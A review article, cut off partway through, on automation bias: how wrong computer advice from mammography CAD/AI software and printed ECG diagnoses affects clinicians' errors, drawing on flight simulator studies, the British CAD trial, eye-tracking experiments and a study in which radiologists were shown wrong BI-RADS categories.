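# Automation bias from wrong computer advice in mammography and electrocardiogram reading

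## What the software shows and how a clinician's errors are counted

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own reading. Psychologists first described it in aviation, but medicine is a good place to study it because two common tests have come with computer advice for decades. Software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) since 1998, and the machines that record electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, often print a diagnosis. If a clinician follows wrong advice, a cancer that the software didn't mark may go unreported, or a patient with a healthy heart may get treatment for a heart attack.

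Deference means letting the software's output determine a decision the clinician would otherwise have made differently. It is hard to identify mainly because nobody can observe what the same clinician would have decided about the same patient on the same day without the software.

### Reading a mammogram and an ECG

In breast screening, women without symptoms have mammograms at regular intervals. The standard examination consists of two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side, so that a lump hidden behind dense tissue in one view may show in the other. The reader (a radiologist or, in some countries, a specially trained radiographer) compares the two breasts, looks at any images from earlier rounds, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A diagnosis comes later, after more imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy. In the United States, one reader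 usually decides alone. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two readers examine the images separately and a third reader or a discussion settles any disagreement.

A standard ECG, recorded from electrodes on the chest and limbs, shows twelve "leads", each a plot of voltage against time from a different angle on the heart. The clinician reads off the rate and rhythm, measures intervals, and looks at the shape of the waves. In one type of heart attack, ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a normally flat stretch of the trace rises above the baseline. A clinician reading an ECG can often compare it with the patient's symptoms, history and blood tests, whereas someone reading screening mammograms has little besides the images.

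### Marks, grades and printed diagnoses

Computer-aided detection (CAD), the kind of mammography software sold from 1998 until deep learning replaced it, places prompts on the image over areas that the reader should examine. A prompt gives little more than a location. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on how these tools affect radiologists' decisions, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the aim as helping readers notice features they might otherwise miss. The reader still has to decide what the feature is and whether it justifies a recall. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, made the same distinction. Its *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) defines detection software by its purpose of directing attention to parts of an image, and rules out its use to recommend a diagnosis. The 1998 labelling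 of the CAD product that Alberdi and colleagues studied also included an instruction not to dismiss a finding on the grounds that the device had failed to mark it.

A category or score rates how suspicious a finding or a whole case is. Radiologists grade mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, which runs from 1 (nothing to report) through 3 (probably benign) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer), with 0 for an incomplete assessment and 6 for a cancer that a biopsy has already proved. Software can suggest a BI-RADS category or produce its own numerical score. US law regulates this software separately from CAD, under eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, but as with CAD, the clinician makes the decisions about diagnosis and treatment. RAPS's chapter *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* reports that most of the computer-aided devices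 introduced in the United States between 1998 and 2016 were detection systems rather than software of this kind.

The computer statement on an ECG goes further than either, because it names a condition in words. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 British clinicians about these statements. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when a tracing had "STEMI" printed at the top but the doctor could find no STEMI. The interviewees split on whether future software should highlight an abnormality, such as the raised segment, or name the disease. One objection to naming the disease was that the software works only from the signal, while the clinician knows something about the patient.

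These outputs also differ in how hard they are to check. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) suggests that a flag on an image is easy to check because the clinician can look at the spot, whereas checking a diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis and has chatbots in mind more than ECG machines. In mammography, it applies to false prompts but not to missing ones, which the reader can catch only by searching the images in full.

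Readers also do not always keep detection separate from classification. Alberdi and colleagues cite a field study of CAD in which one reader said that a case would probably not have been recalled without the prompt, but that a recall was likely with it. Other readers in that study decided against recall because there was no prompt. In both instances the readers had already seen something and were using the software to help classify it, a use that the labelling and the regulator exclude.

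### When the advice appears

With CAD, the reader usually makes an unaided reading first, without seeing the software's output, then switches on the prompts, checks for anything overlooked and revises the first opinion if necessary. The FDA's guidance to manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), distinguishes this "second reader" arrangement from concurrent reading, where the output is available at any time during the interpretation. On an electrocardiogram, the computer statement is typically already on the tracing when the clinician picks it up, so the clinician must deliberately avoid looking at it to make an unaided reading.

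Clinicians who form an opinion first can compare the computer's advice with it, and a few of the doctors whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed used the computer statement mainly in this way. But reading first does not guarantee independence. Alberdi and colleagues raise the possibility that a reader who knows the prompts are coming will let a doubtful case pass on the first look because more information will follow. If no prompt appears, the case stays at "no recall". The software has then determined the result, even though the reader followed the procedure and never changed a decision. This is a conjecture, but it matters for how the effect is measured.

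### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases correctly identified. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases correctly identified as such, and prevalence is the share of all cases that have the disease. Take 10,000 screened women, of whom 68 have breast cancer, a prevalence of 0.68%. The readers recall 50 of the 68, along with 149 of the 9,932 women who do not have cancer. Then:

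- sensitivity = 50 / 68 = 74%
- specificity = (9,932 − 149) / 9,932 = 98.5%

These numbers are close to those Sánchez reports for ordinary double reading in MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial. A cancer in one of the 18 women whom the readers passed is called an interval cancer if it is found before her next scheduled screen. Healthy women far outnumber women with cancer, so only one recall in four (50 of 199) finds a cancer, even though the readers are right about 98.5% of the healthy women.

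Experiments rarely match these proportions. In a British test of CAD whose data Alberdi and colleagues re-analysed, 60 of the 180 cases were cancers. Readers with the same sensitivity and specificity would recall about 44 of those cancers and two healthy women, so nearly every recall would be correct. Researchers use such enriched test sets, with far more disease or software errors than practice contains, because they would otherwise need some 10,000 mammograms to get 68 cancers. But people may read differently when a third of the cases are cancers, and the FDA warns manufacturers in its guidance that enrichment will probably alter readers' performance.

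Sensitivity and specificity also describe the software. CAD designers accepted many false marks to get high sensitivity. The product in the British test had a reported sensitivity of up to 90%, but in one study it put an average of 2.06 prompts on each case.

### Four combinations of software and clinician

On any case the software is right or wrong, and so is the clinician.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
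|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | Both would have been right anyway, or the advice rescued the case | The clinician overlooked or dismissed good advice |
| **Software wrong** | The clinician overrode or ignored bad advice | Possible omission or commission error |

Both errors of interest fall in the bottom right-hand cell. An omission error is a failure to act because the software did not flag a problem. For example, CAD leaves a cancer unmarked and the reader does not recall the woman, or the machine prints "normal ECG" over a heart attack and the doctor sends the patient home. A commission error is an action based on incorrect software output, such as recalling a woman because CAD marked harmless tissue. A single computer statement can produce both errors if the doctor treats the condition it names and misses the one the patient has.

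The rules for assigning cases to cells are cruder than they look in the table. Alberdi and colleagues counted CAD as right on a cancer if at least one prompt fell on it, however many fell elsewhere, and as wrong on a healthy woman if it placed any prompt. They counted a reader's recall of a woman with cancer as correct even if the reader was worried about the wrong part of the breast. When they went back to 5,839 of the readers' written reports, covering 59 cancers, they found that about 13.5% of the recalls were based on features that were not the cancer. The proportion was much the same with and without CAD.

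### The flight simulator experiments

The vocabulary comes from work on cockpit automation at NASA in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term "automation bias" in 1996, in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Alberdi and colleagues trace it to a later article, *Automation Bias* (1998), in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights where they could make omission and commission errors. When describing their decisions afterwards, pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there.

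The idea that automation made people less vigilant was still a working assumption. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested it on 80 students at a desktop flight simulator. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Half the students had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The other half had only the gauges and a map. Students with the monitor knew that it could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

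The monitor stayed silent on six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, against 0.18 in the group without it. On another six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. On the 88 events where the monitor worked properly, they did better than the unaided group (83.0 correct responses against 71.9), and they were still ahead over all 100. The total therefore shows that the monitor helped overall, but not the harm it did on the events where it failed. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about doctors, but medical researchers adopted the study's design.

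### When following advice is an error

Students in the simulator were plainly wrong to follow the monitor when it contradicted the gauges, because they knew the gauges were more reliable. A mammogram reader has no similarly reliable source to check the software against. The images are ambiguous, the software is often right, and the correct answer is known only later, from a biopsy or an interval cancer.

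A clinician who follows wrong advice has therefore not necessarily reasoned badly, because the absence of a prompt is itself evidence. Suppose that CAD leaves no marks on 10% of mammograms with cancer and 30% of those without it (the second figure is invented for illustration). Among the 10,000 women above, about seven with cancer and 2,980 without it would then have unmarked mammograms, so the chance of cancer in an unmarked case would be less than 1 in 400, compared with about 1 in 150 overall. A reader who is undecided about a faint shadow has some reason to let the missing prompt settle the decision. Alberdi and colleagues accordingly point out that telling readers to disregard prompts when judging a feature could be "normatively incorrect", meaning that it would prescribe worse decisions than giving the prompts their proper weight.

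Following the advice becomes an error when better evidence was available, meaning that the cancer showed clearly enough that the reader would have acted on it without the software. Researchers can test this by having readers judge the same cases unaided. If they do no better, the advice did not mislead them, though it may have been useless.

Counting the cases where software and reader were both wrong will not do instead, because hard cases are hard for both. In the British data, CAD tended to fail on the same cancers that readers missed unaided. If readers with CAD miss 60 of 100 unmarked cancers, and comparable readers without it miss 50, wrong advice accounts for a net ten misses and not for 60. In general:

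harm from wrong advice = error rate with the advice − error rate unaided, on the same cases

For the silent events in the simulator, this gives 41% − 3%, or 38 percentage points. Skitka could not calculate this for commission errors, because students without a monitor had no wrong instructions to follow. In medicine, both kinds of error have a baseline, because unaided readers also recall healthy women and unaided doctors also misread ECGs.

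Alberdi and colleagues gave readers a set of mammograms with many cancers that CAD had missed, always with the prompts showing. They intended only to estimate how often readers made errors. The readers did so poorly that the group had a second, equivalent set of readers read the same films without prompts. Without this baseline, they could not tell whether the errors came from bad advice or from difficult films.

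Separate groups reading with and without the software may differ in skill. Having the same readers do both avoids that, but they may remember cases, so the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions. The quickest design takes both readings in one sitting and uses the first, unaided one as the control. If readers relax on the first reading because they know prompts are coming, they will do worse than in a true unaided reading, and the comparison will understate the harm.

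## Cancers the software leaves unmarked

The readers who did so badly on films that CAD had got wrong had all taken part in an earlier, larger British trial, in which the same product had appeared to make no difference. The later experiment grew out of that trial, whose data give a second, much smaller estimate of the harm from missing prompts.

### The British trial

Taylor, Champness and colleagues, in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (2005), tested whether CAD was worth having in breast screening. One hope was that a radiographer with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader. The 50 readers were 30 consultant radiologists and 20 people with lower qualifications, mostly radiographers. Each read the 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Screening had found 40 of the 60 cancers.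 The other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists, after reviewing the earlier films, judged the original readers to have missed.

The prompts had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. Taylor and colleagues thought that readers might make better use of the prompts if they had more time to get used to them.

The result was puzzling because the prompts held information that the readers needed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) reported in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* that, without prompts, the readers got 741 of their 2,994 decisions about cancers wrong, or 24.7%. CAD had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those 741 decisions. They calculated that the error rate would have fallen to 14.3% if the readers had acted on every correct prompt and still found all the cancers they found without prompts. Instead, the readers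 still missed cancers that CAD had marked, and with prompts they also missed some that they had recalled without them.

Alberdi's group then counted the cancers on which a reader was right in one session and wrong in the other:

| | Right only with prompts | Right only without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **CAD had marked the cancer** | 147 | 113 |
| **CAD had missed it** | 73 | 89 |

The prompts improved 220 decisions and made 202 worse, so the trial found little overall effect. Many of these changes must be ordinary inconsistency, since readers often change their minds about a difficult film. But inconsistency alone would not explain why decisions tended to improve when CAD was right and get worse when it was wrong (p = 0.027).

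The net loss on the cancers that CAD missed was only 16 decisions. With about 16 such cancers and 50 readers, there were roughly 800 decisions in total, so the loss was about two percentage points.

### The same 60 cases with and without prompts

The group included reliability engineers, who predict how often a system of two parts will fail. To do that for a reader and a machine, they needed the probability that the reader errs on a cancer when the machine has already erred. Sixteen cancers were too few to estimate this. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled a new set of 60 cases from films that the manufacturer had used to train its algorithm.

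Thirty of the cases were cancers, and CAD had missed 20 of them. It had placed no marks on nine of those and had marked only areas away from the cancer on the other 11. A set of 60 cases in the original trial had contained about five missed cancers. The researchers otherwise kept the new set as similar to the old ones as they could, and they did not tell the readers that CAD would perform much worse. They wanted readers to treat the session like the earlier ones, because readers who knew that CAD was failing might have used it differently.

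Twenty readers from the trial read the cases once, with prompts. Their average sensitivity was 52%, compared with 76% with prompts in the trial and about 80% in ordinary practice. Nineteen other readers then read the same films without prompts and had a sensitivity of 68%. The table shows the share of correct decisions for each kind of case.

| | Number of cases | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
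| **Cancer, correctly marked** | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| **Cancer, marked only in the wrong place** | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| **Cancer, unmarked** | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| **Healthy, with false marks** | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| **Healthy, unmarked** | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The films were hard to read, since unaided readers missed more than half of the unmarked cancers. But readers with CAD missed 79% of them, a harm of 25 percentage points. The harm was 13 points on cancers with marks only in the wrong place. Both differences are statistically significant, but the difference on correctly marked cancers is not. A majority of the readers with CAD recalled only one of the nine unmarked cancers, and two of the nine were missed by all 20 of these readers. Six unaided readers recalled one of those two cancers, and four recalled the other.

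To check whether some of the cancers were impossible to see on the film, the researchers asked six of the most experienced unaided readers to look again at all 30, knowing where each one was. They concluded that six were probably undetectable. On some of these, even a magnifying glass over the right spot had revealed nothing. Without those six cancers, overall sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without it. For the remaining unmarked cancers the figures were 33% and 54%, and for those with marks only in the wrong place they were 55% and 67%. All three differences were still significant.

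"Undetectable" may be too strong a word for the six cancers. Four of them were unmarked, and the published percentages imply that unaided readers recalled those four about a third of the time, compared with about one time in sixteen for readers with CAD. Some of the unaided recalls may have been lucky, prompted by concern about another part of the breast. Either way, excluding these cancers reduces the measured harm, so the remaining 21-point gap is the more cautious figure.

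The paper contradicts itself in two places. The abstract states that CAD output was incorrect for 50% of the cancers, but the body and the table of cases both give 20 out of 30. (Half of the cases were cancers, which may be where the 50% came from.) The text also puts CAD's specificity on the new set at 27%, close to its level in the trial, but the table shows no marks on 18 of the 30 healthy cases, which is 60%. The second discrepancy matters more for interpreting the results. In the trial, each set had contained 7 to 13 films without marks, of which only one or two were cancers. If the table is right, the new set had 27 unmarked films, including nine cancers, and nobody had warned the readers of the change.

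They do not seem to have noticed, although CAD had missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards, but eight of those ten thought the new cases were as easy as the old ones or easier. Five said the prompts had been more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

### How far the two groups were comparable

Because the researchers added the unaided readings as an afterthought, they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but the group with CAD had twice as many radiologists (12 of 20, against 6 of 19), which if anything should have helped it.

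A harder problem is that the readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every row of the table, whether the women were healthy, had cancers that CAD missed, or had cancers that CAD marked correctly. A group more reluctant to recall women would produce the same pattern without CAD.

One way to allow for this is to compare the odds of recall (recalls divided by non-recalls), since percentages move less when they are already close to 0 or 100. For correctly marked cancers, the odds roughly halved, from 9 to 1 without CAD to about 4.3 to 1 with it. They also fell to about half, or a little more, for cancers marked only in the wrong place and for both kinds of healthy case. For unmarked cancers, they fell to less than a third. A general reluctance to recall could explain a halving everywhere, but not the extra fall for unmarked cancers. Some of the 25 points may therefore be due to the readers'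 general reluctance rather than the software, though working with CAD may have made the group reluctant.

### Whether readers ignore the prompts

Unlike this experiment, the trial compared the same people reading the same films in both conditions. But nearly all of CAD's marks were false, so readers might have learned to ignore them, which would explain the null result.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, tested this with the paper forms from the trial, on which readers had marked each area that caught their attention and graded its suspicion from 1 to 5. The test covered the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. A radiologist with access to the biopsy reports identified 82 features of cancer on those films. CAD had correctly prompted 48 of them and left the other 34 unmarked, except for one that it prompted as the wrong type of abnormality.

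If the readers had ignored CAD, they would have marked these features equally often in both sessions. With the prompts in view, they marked the 48 prompted features 1.6 percentage points more often, and the other 34 features 4.7 points less often. Both changes are statistically significant. Averaged over all 82 features, they nearly cancel:

(48 × 1.63 − 34 × 4.70) / 82 = −1.0 percentage points

CAD moved the readers' attention from some cancers to others, but an evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that it had no effect.

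Readers also responded to false prompts, and more strongly than to true ones. A prompt on harmless tissue made them 12.3 points more likely to mark the spot and 4.9 points more likely to call it suspicious. For a prompt on a cancer, both increases were 2.8 points. There was more room for an increase on harmless tissue, because readers would mostly have ignored it without a prompt, but these results still strongly suggest that readers had not stopped looking at the prompts.

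Correct prompts helped the less accurate majority of readers, mostly on features of moderate difficulty, but the best 10 to 20% seemed to do worse on some features that CAD had correctly marked. The researchers suggest that the prompts distracted these readers, or that after so many false prompts they had come to treat a prompt on a borderline feature as a reason for doubt. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so its results are better read as a hypothesis.

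In the trial data, the estimated drop in readers' performance from a missing prompt was 4.7 points per feature, and about two points per decision on the cancers that CAD missed. In the follow-up experiment, it was 25 points. The trial had the better design, but it contained very few films without any marks. Most of its unprompted features were probably on films where CAD had marked something else, and those marks at least kept the reader looking at the case. Readers may be much more easily persuaded that a film is normal when it has no marks at all. The trial cannot settle this because its three sets contained only one or two unmarked cancers each.

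### Less searching or false reassurance

A missing prompt could lead to a missed cancer in two ways. The reader might assume that an unmarked film is normal, search it less thoroughly and not see the cancer. This is the loss of vigilance that the flight simulator researchers had in mind. Alternatively, the reader might see the cancer, be unsure what it is, and take the missing prompt as a sign that it is harmless. Using the missing prompt this way doesn't involve a loss of vigilance and is not always a mistake.

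In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues thought that reassurance and reduced attention were both likely. A year later they leaned towards reassurance, writing that they had found no evidence of reduced attention in the trial or the follow-up experiment. They did have evidence of reassurance from the field study of CAD, in which researchers sat with readers and asked them to think aloud. But that method was bound to favour reassurance, because readers can explain why a shadow does not merit a recall but cannot mention one they never noticed.

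Readers marked fewer of the unprompted cancers at any grade of suspicion, which could mean that they did not see them. If the lack of a prompt had only reassured them, they might still have marked these cancers but graded them as less suspicious. However, readers may not record a shadow they have judged harmless, so their forms also do not show whether they overlooked the cancers or dismissed them.

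Eye tracking offers a more direct test, because it records where the reader looked. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine used it to study lung nodules that radiologists had missed on chest X-rays. They called a miss a search error if the radiologist's eyes never landed on the nodule, a recognition error if the eyes rested near it for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if they rested there longer. They took a brief look to mean that the nodule had not stood out from the background, and a longer one to mean that the radiologist had presumably recognised something but judged it wrongly. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. Even though these radiologists had no software, most of their misses happened after they had looked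 in the right place.

If missing prompts work by cutting the search short, they should add search errors. If they work by reassurance, they should add decision errors.

### Eye movements when AI misses a cancer

Two decades after the British trial, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The full study, *Automation bias in action*, appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Lunit's software scores regions of the mammogram from 0 to 100 for suspicion, and in this experiment it displayed a prompt for any region scoring 10 or more. Everyone read 60 cases without the software and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. Forty were cancers, of which the software correctly marked 26 and missed 14. It also displayed false prompts on 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

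On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. This drop of 32 percentage points is slightly larger than the one in the 2004 experiment. The two studies have different weaknesses, since one compared separate groups and the other always put the unaided reading first, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

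The changes in gaze were much smaller. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with the AI, down from 0.47 without it. On the healthy cases with false prompts, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the abstract by Taib and colleagues reports them for the false prompts, as does another press account, Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026).

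In a passage Hall quotes, the researchers link the gaze data to the lost sensitivity. They say that readers searched less when the AI had failed to highlight the right area, and lesions went undetected. AuntMinnieEurope's commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* also presents the eye-tracking results as the explanation.

The numbers support this only weakly. Median reading times in the study ranged from 25 seconds for cases without prompts to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Over 30 seconds, a drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second amounts to about one fixation fewer out of 14, but the typical reader lost four or five cancers out of 14. Losing one fixation could make that difference only if it would have landed on the cancer. The average might also hide a few readings in which the search stopped very early. A fixation rate for the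 whole case cannot show whether either happened, because it does not record whether the eyes reached the lesion. Reassurance would also produce small changes in gaze and a large change in decisions, because readers would look at much the same places but reach a different verdict.

### The order of the two rounds

Another difficulty is that every reader did the unaided round first. They may have recalled fewer women in the second round for a reason unconnected with the AI, such as having decided after the first that they were recalling too many. This would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, and they did both. On the 14 healthy cases with false prompts, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader correctly cleared three of the 14 in the first round and five or six in the second.

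This probably isn't the whole explanation. A drop of 32 points is large for a second reading, and the six-week gap between readings was longer than the four weeks the FDA recommends. According to the researchers' remarks in Hall, the eye movements also changed only on cases where the AI was wrong. If familiarity had made the readers hurry, their eye movements should also have changed on the 26 correctly marked cancers, the largest group in the set.

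The readers' sensitivity on those 26 cancers could also help distinguish automation bias from a general reluctance to recall. Reluctance would have lowered it, whereas automation bias would have left it unchanged or raised it. But the abstract gives the readers' accuracy only for the cases that the AI got wrong. The study would have avoided the problem if half of the readers had started with the AI, as half did with CAD in the British trial.

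The researchers acknowledge other limits. The study tested one company's product, included few healthy cases without prompts, and used readers who had little experience of working with AI. The 2004 readers, by contrast, had come to know CAD over a long trial. If the fall in sensitivity is real, it happened without years of habit.

### Why false prompts seemed to help

The rise in specificity seems surprising given the British findings, where false prompts made readers more suspicious of harmless tissue. In an editorial that Hall summarises, the radiologist Paola Clauser interpreted the rise as a sign that experienced readers judge false prompts well, even though they are vulnerable when the AI misses a cancer.

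The scores shown with the AI's prompts suggest a different interpretation. Unlike CAD's marks, each prompt came with a score, which could be as low as 10 out of 100. One healthy case, reproduced by AuntMinnie, had three prompts, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on that film without the AI, and only two did so with it. The researchers counted the case as a false positive for the AI, but the low scores could easily have reassured a reader who was already worried about the film.

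If that happened often, the two results have the same cause. Readers would have lowered their suspicion when the AI showed little or none, which helped them clear healthy women but also led them to overlook cancers the AI had missed. The data would then provide little evidence of how well experienced readers resist a confident false alarm, which experiments with wrong category suggestions test more directly.

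The researchers concluded that a missed cancer does more damage than a false prompt, and that manufacturers should set the threshold for prompts accordingly.

### When a narrower search pays off

Reading with AI can also narrow a radiologist's visual search without doing harm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, 75 of them with cancer. The radiologists read both unaided and with a system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

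| | Unaided | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Area under the curve** | 0.93 | 0.97 | <0.001 |
| **Sensitivity** | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| **Specificity** | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| **Share of the breast covered by fixations** | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| **Time spent looking at the lesion** | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| **Reading time** | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |

The area under the curve rose significantly. It is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Sensitivity and specificity also rose, but those gains could be due to chance. The readers spent about as long on each case as before, but looked longer at the lesions and less at the rest of the breast.

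With AI, the readers in the Dutch-led study looked at about a seventh less of the breast but became more accurate, because the AI was usually right about where to look. That reduction is proportionally larger than the 6% drop in fixation rate that Taib's group measured on missed cancers. The two measures differ, but the comparison makes it harder to blame a large loss of sensitivity on a slight drop in searching. The researchers in the Dutch-led study also sorted the missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors, and found no significant difference between reading with and without AI.

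These are averages over a set on which the AI did very well. They show that readers gain from following a good system, but not what happens when it occasionally leaves a cancer unmarked in the part of the breast that now gets less attention. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes *Radiology*, Jessie Gommers warned that relying too much on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers. She thought the risk was relatively low because such systems have become so accurate. She also suggested that low scores had probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases. The same reassurance would make them more likely to miss a cancer that the AI had given a low score.

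The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe drew the opposite lesson from the study. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, he pointed out that the AI alone had outperformed the radiologists working with it, so they "could have had more faith" in it on these films. The readers in Taib's experiment needed less faith in their AI, at least on the 14 cancers it missed. Readers in both studies were unable to tell from the screen alone whether a case called for more trust in the AI or less.

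## Wrong assessment categories suggested to radiologists

Unlike a prompt, a suggested BI-RADS category gives readers an answer on the same scale they have to use, so a reader with no firm opinion can copy it. It can also reassure more explicitly than CAD, because a suggested category of 2 means that any finding is benign, while the absence of prompts on a film has no such definite meaning.

The effect of a wrong category depends on where the error falls on the scale. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) notes that a category helps doctors decide on the next step and is not itself a diagnosis. Women in categories 1 and 2 generally return to routine screening, while category 3 leads to an early repeat examination and categories 4 and 5 lead to a biopsy. Rating a cancer 3 instead of 4 can therefore delay its diagnosis by months, whereas a healthy woman's care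 is the same whether she is rated 1 or 2.

The main psychological concern is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first judgment one sees. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, an article on improving mammogram reading, describes radiologists who stick to an initial diagnosis despite conflicting information, often because they rely too heavily on an earlier report. In its example, a radiologist in 2015 judged a 43-year-old woman's microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) benign. Five years later, a different radiologist noticed that they had slowly increased in number and looked suspicious, and a biopsy found an early form of breast cancer.

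A suggested category could have the same effect as that earlier report. The advice may not need to come from a machine to have this effect. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases.

### Twelve wrong suggestions among forty

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether radiologists would accept a wrong category. They had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a newly developed AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The interface appeared to analyse each mammogram and then displayed the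 result with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that the reader could switch off.

The table shows how often each group gave the correct category. The average years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| | Number of readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
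| **Inexperienced** | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop was statistically significant in every group. On the 12 cases with wrong suggestions, the average inexperienced reader gave the correct category for two or three, and the average very experienced reader for five or six.

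Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias for these cases, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. This partly supports the view in the editorial on the eye-tracking study that experienced readers are good at judging false alarms. But the abstract reports a difference between the groups only for suggestions that were too high, which lead to commission errors such as unnecessary biopsies. It does not indicate that experience protects readers equally well from suggestions that are too low, which could lead them to miss a cancer.

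### What the missing unaided reading hides

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% is much larger than anything in the experiments on missing prompts, but the results are not directly comparable. Nobody in this experiment read without suggestions, so the harm from wrong suggestions cannot be separated from the benefit of correct ones. The 60-point gap includes both. If the wrong suggestions happened to fall on harder mammograms, the gap also includes the effect of that difficulty.

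Correct suggestions could improve accuracy a lot, because matching the exact category is hard. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, found that radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) agreed with experts' categories in only 46.6% of their unaided readings. If the inexperienced readers had been equally accurate without help, correct suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 33 percentage points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 27. This is only an illustration, since the residents had at most a year of breast imaging experience and read different cases.

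The lack of a baseline also affects the comparison between groups. Suppose that, unaided, the very experienced readers would have graded 70% of the 12 cases correctly and the inexperienced readers 45%. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered both groups' accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The very experienced readers would have deferred to the suggestions just as much, and scored higher only because they were better at reading mammograms.

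A reader who copied every suggestion in the second set would have been right on 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. If the percentages in the table hold for that set, the inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of the cases, the moderately experienced on 64% and the very experienced on 71%. Most readers would then have scored higher by copying every suggestion. However, the score counts every wrong category equally, so it does not show that doing this would have been safer for patients.

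Because the AI was simulated, the experiment also cannot show how readers respond to real software's mistakes. These may cluster on certain kinds of image, which readers might learn to recognise or find just as difficult. Sánchez notes that the error rate was far higher than in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. These differences could bias the result in different directions, because radiologists might check suggestions more carefully when a patient's treatment depends on them, but have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

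### Advice before and after the reader's own judgment

A later experiment included an unaided reading and used the output of a working algorithm. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. Two had low experience, two medium and two high. They all read the full set first unaided, then with the AI's suggested categories, and finally with both the categories and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings.

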